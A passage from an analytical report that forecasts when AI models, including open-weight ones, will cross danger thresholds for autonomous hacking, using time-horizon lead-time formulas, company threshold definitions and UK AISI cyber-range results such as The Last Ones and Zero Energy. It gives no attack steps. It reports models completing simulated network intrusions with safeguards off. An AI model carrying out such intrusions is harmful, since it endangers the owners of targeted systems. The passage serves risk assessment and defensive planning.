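But GLM-5.2's four-month delay gives little idea of how soon an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview, because GLM-5.2, released in June, matched models from February, before the jump in April. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps. In July, leading US models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3, the best open-weight model, and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

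A lower price partly offsets the delay. AISI estimates that a long attempt on a simulated network cost $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so an attacker could make nearly two attempts with GLM-5.2 for the price of one with Opus 4.6.

### Lead time

On a time-horizon scale, the time left before AI reaches a danger threshold is

lead time = log₂(threshold / current horizon) × doubling time.

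Suppose, as an arbitrary illustration, that the threshold is 50% success on hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon was 3.1 hours in February 2026, so the threshold was 3.7 doublings away, or 21 months at Lyptus's 5.7 months per doubling. The table shows how this estimate changes if the true threshold is four times shorter or longer, or if the doubling time is AISI's 4.7 months or Lyptus's long-run 9.8 months.

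| Threshold in human time | Lead time at 4.7 months per doubling | At 5.7 months | At 9.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 8 months | 10 months | 17 months |
| 40 hours | 17 months | 21 months | 36 months |
| 160 hours | 27 months | 32 months | 56 months |

A factor of four is two doublings, so misplacing the threshold by that much moves the date by two doubling times, or 11.4 months in the middle column, however far away the threshold is. An error in the doubling time changes the lead time by the same percentage, so its effect in months grows with distance. With 3.7 doublings to go, the doubling time would have to be wrong by 54% to move the date as much as a fourfold error in the threshold would. With eight doublings to go, a 25% error would be enough. When the threshold seems less than two doublings away, a fourfold error can mean that AI has already crossed it.

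Estimates of human time are often wrong by nearly this much. Barry recalls hearing that, for some of METR's tasks, only 60% of the estimated times were within a factor of 3 of the measured times. At Lyptus's rate, an error of a factor of 3 moves the date by nine months.

Published ranges for crossing dates can leave out uncertainty about the tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's software trend to a workday, a week, a month and a year of human work. It calculates its ranges by resampling the AI models 10,000 times, so they reflect differences between the models chosen but not uncertainty about the tasks. The study also follows METR in leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours, so the newest ones don't affect the slope.

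AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, allows a rough check on the formula. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take an expert about 20 hours. Starting from the 3.1-hour horizon of February 2026, the formula predicts 50% success on 20-hour tasks after 15 months. The version of Mythos Preview released two months later completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens each. Starting from GPT-5.3 Codex's 10.5-hour horizon with 10 million tokens, the formula predicts 5 months, so the low token budget accounts for about ten of the thirteen months of error. One network is not a representative sample of 20-hour tasks, but someone using the published horizon to plan defenses would have expected over a year more to prepare than they got.

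### Thresholds in company frameworks

The lead-time formula needs a threshold in hours, and OpenAI's framework doesn't provide one. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an AI model reaches the Critical level in hacking if it meets either of two conditions. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Or, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-protected targets. The definition contains no time horizon, index score, success rate or budget. (Anthropic's threshold for AI research, a doubling of the rate of progress, is at least a number.)

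OpenAI had little warning that a model might reach this threshold. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Earlier models had been at the level below, "High". On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra met the Critical definition. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards, after delaying parts of its development.

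Graded results from outside testers can show the size of such a step. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on attacks against real systems. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on "easy" challenges, from 15% to 30% on "medium" ones and from 17% to 39% on "hard" ones. In logits, the gains are 2.3, 0.9 and 1.1. GPT-5.6 Sol had done slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels are a poor guide to difficulty for AI. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges, so these can still be used to measure later models, but the results don't show how far either model is from that level.

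Other companies also cite pass rates as evidence in their safety reports. In Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro under its own framework, the model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks. Mythos Preview later scored 29.2% on this benchmark and GPT-6 Astra scored 59%. The score of 0% was correct, but readers could not tell from it how close AI was to succeeding. To place a company's threshold on a scale, researchers would need a set of well-protected targets, the time experts need to attack them, a success rate and a token budget. The expert times would be the hardest to get, because finding an unknown flaw may take a person a day or a year.

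AISI built something close to such a target with Zero Energy, a simulated network with strong protections and no deliberately planted route in. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that it took five months to build and that AISI expected no public AI model to complete it in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded in all 12. Pass/fail results on this test alone would have gone from all failures to all successes between consecutive generations, with no warning.

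Time and cost still distinguish the two successful models. GPT-6 Astra's median attempt took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both models ran with safeguards off and faced no human defenders, and a mistake in the network's setup gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI nevertheless called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as reported in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

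Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to have this ability during 2027. Adding Epoch AI's delay of six to seven months to GPT-6 Astra's release date gives March or April 2027, if the delay stays the same.

### Which success rate matters

AISI's main horizon requires 80% success and Lyptus's requires 50%, but the right level depends on the attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists needing only one success among attackers' advantages, and being able to observe their own networks among defenders'. An attacker who can retry therefore needs only a low success rate, while an intruder who must stay hidden needs a high one.

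The difference in timing is large. Suppose success at hacking falls with task length at the rate typical of METR's software tasks, 0.6 logits per doubling. A success rate of 10% or 90% is then 3.7 doublings away from 50%. With the same starting horizon and growth as before, the threshold on 40-hour tasks has three different dates:

| Success rate required | Lead time from February 2026 |
|---|---|
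| 10% | practically none |
| 50% | 21 months |
| 90% | 42 months |

Moving from 50% to either of the other levels changes the date by nearly twice as much as a fourfold error in the threshold does. The dates would be closer together if the assumed slope were steeper. The low level also overstates the danger to any one target, because repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result.

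Results on The Last Ones show the same spread. By July 2026, Kimi K3 had completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so an attacker willing to accept a 10% chance of success could already use an open-weight model. The best closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten, which meets a 50% threshold but not an 80% one.

AISI's simulated networks mostly don't penalize an AI model for setting off alarms, so their success rates fit the patient attacker better than the one who has to avoid detection. How much a failed attempt sets an attacker back depends on how fast defenders respond. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that a patient attacker can recover and learn from failed attempts. It cites data from the security company Mandiant showing that intruders in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days, more than 20 times as long as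 GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt on Zero Energy. Haigh thinks that attacks by current AI models would be detectable, but detection helps only if someone reacts before the attack is over.
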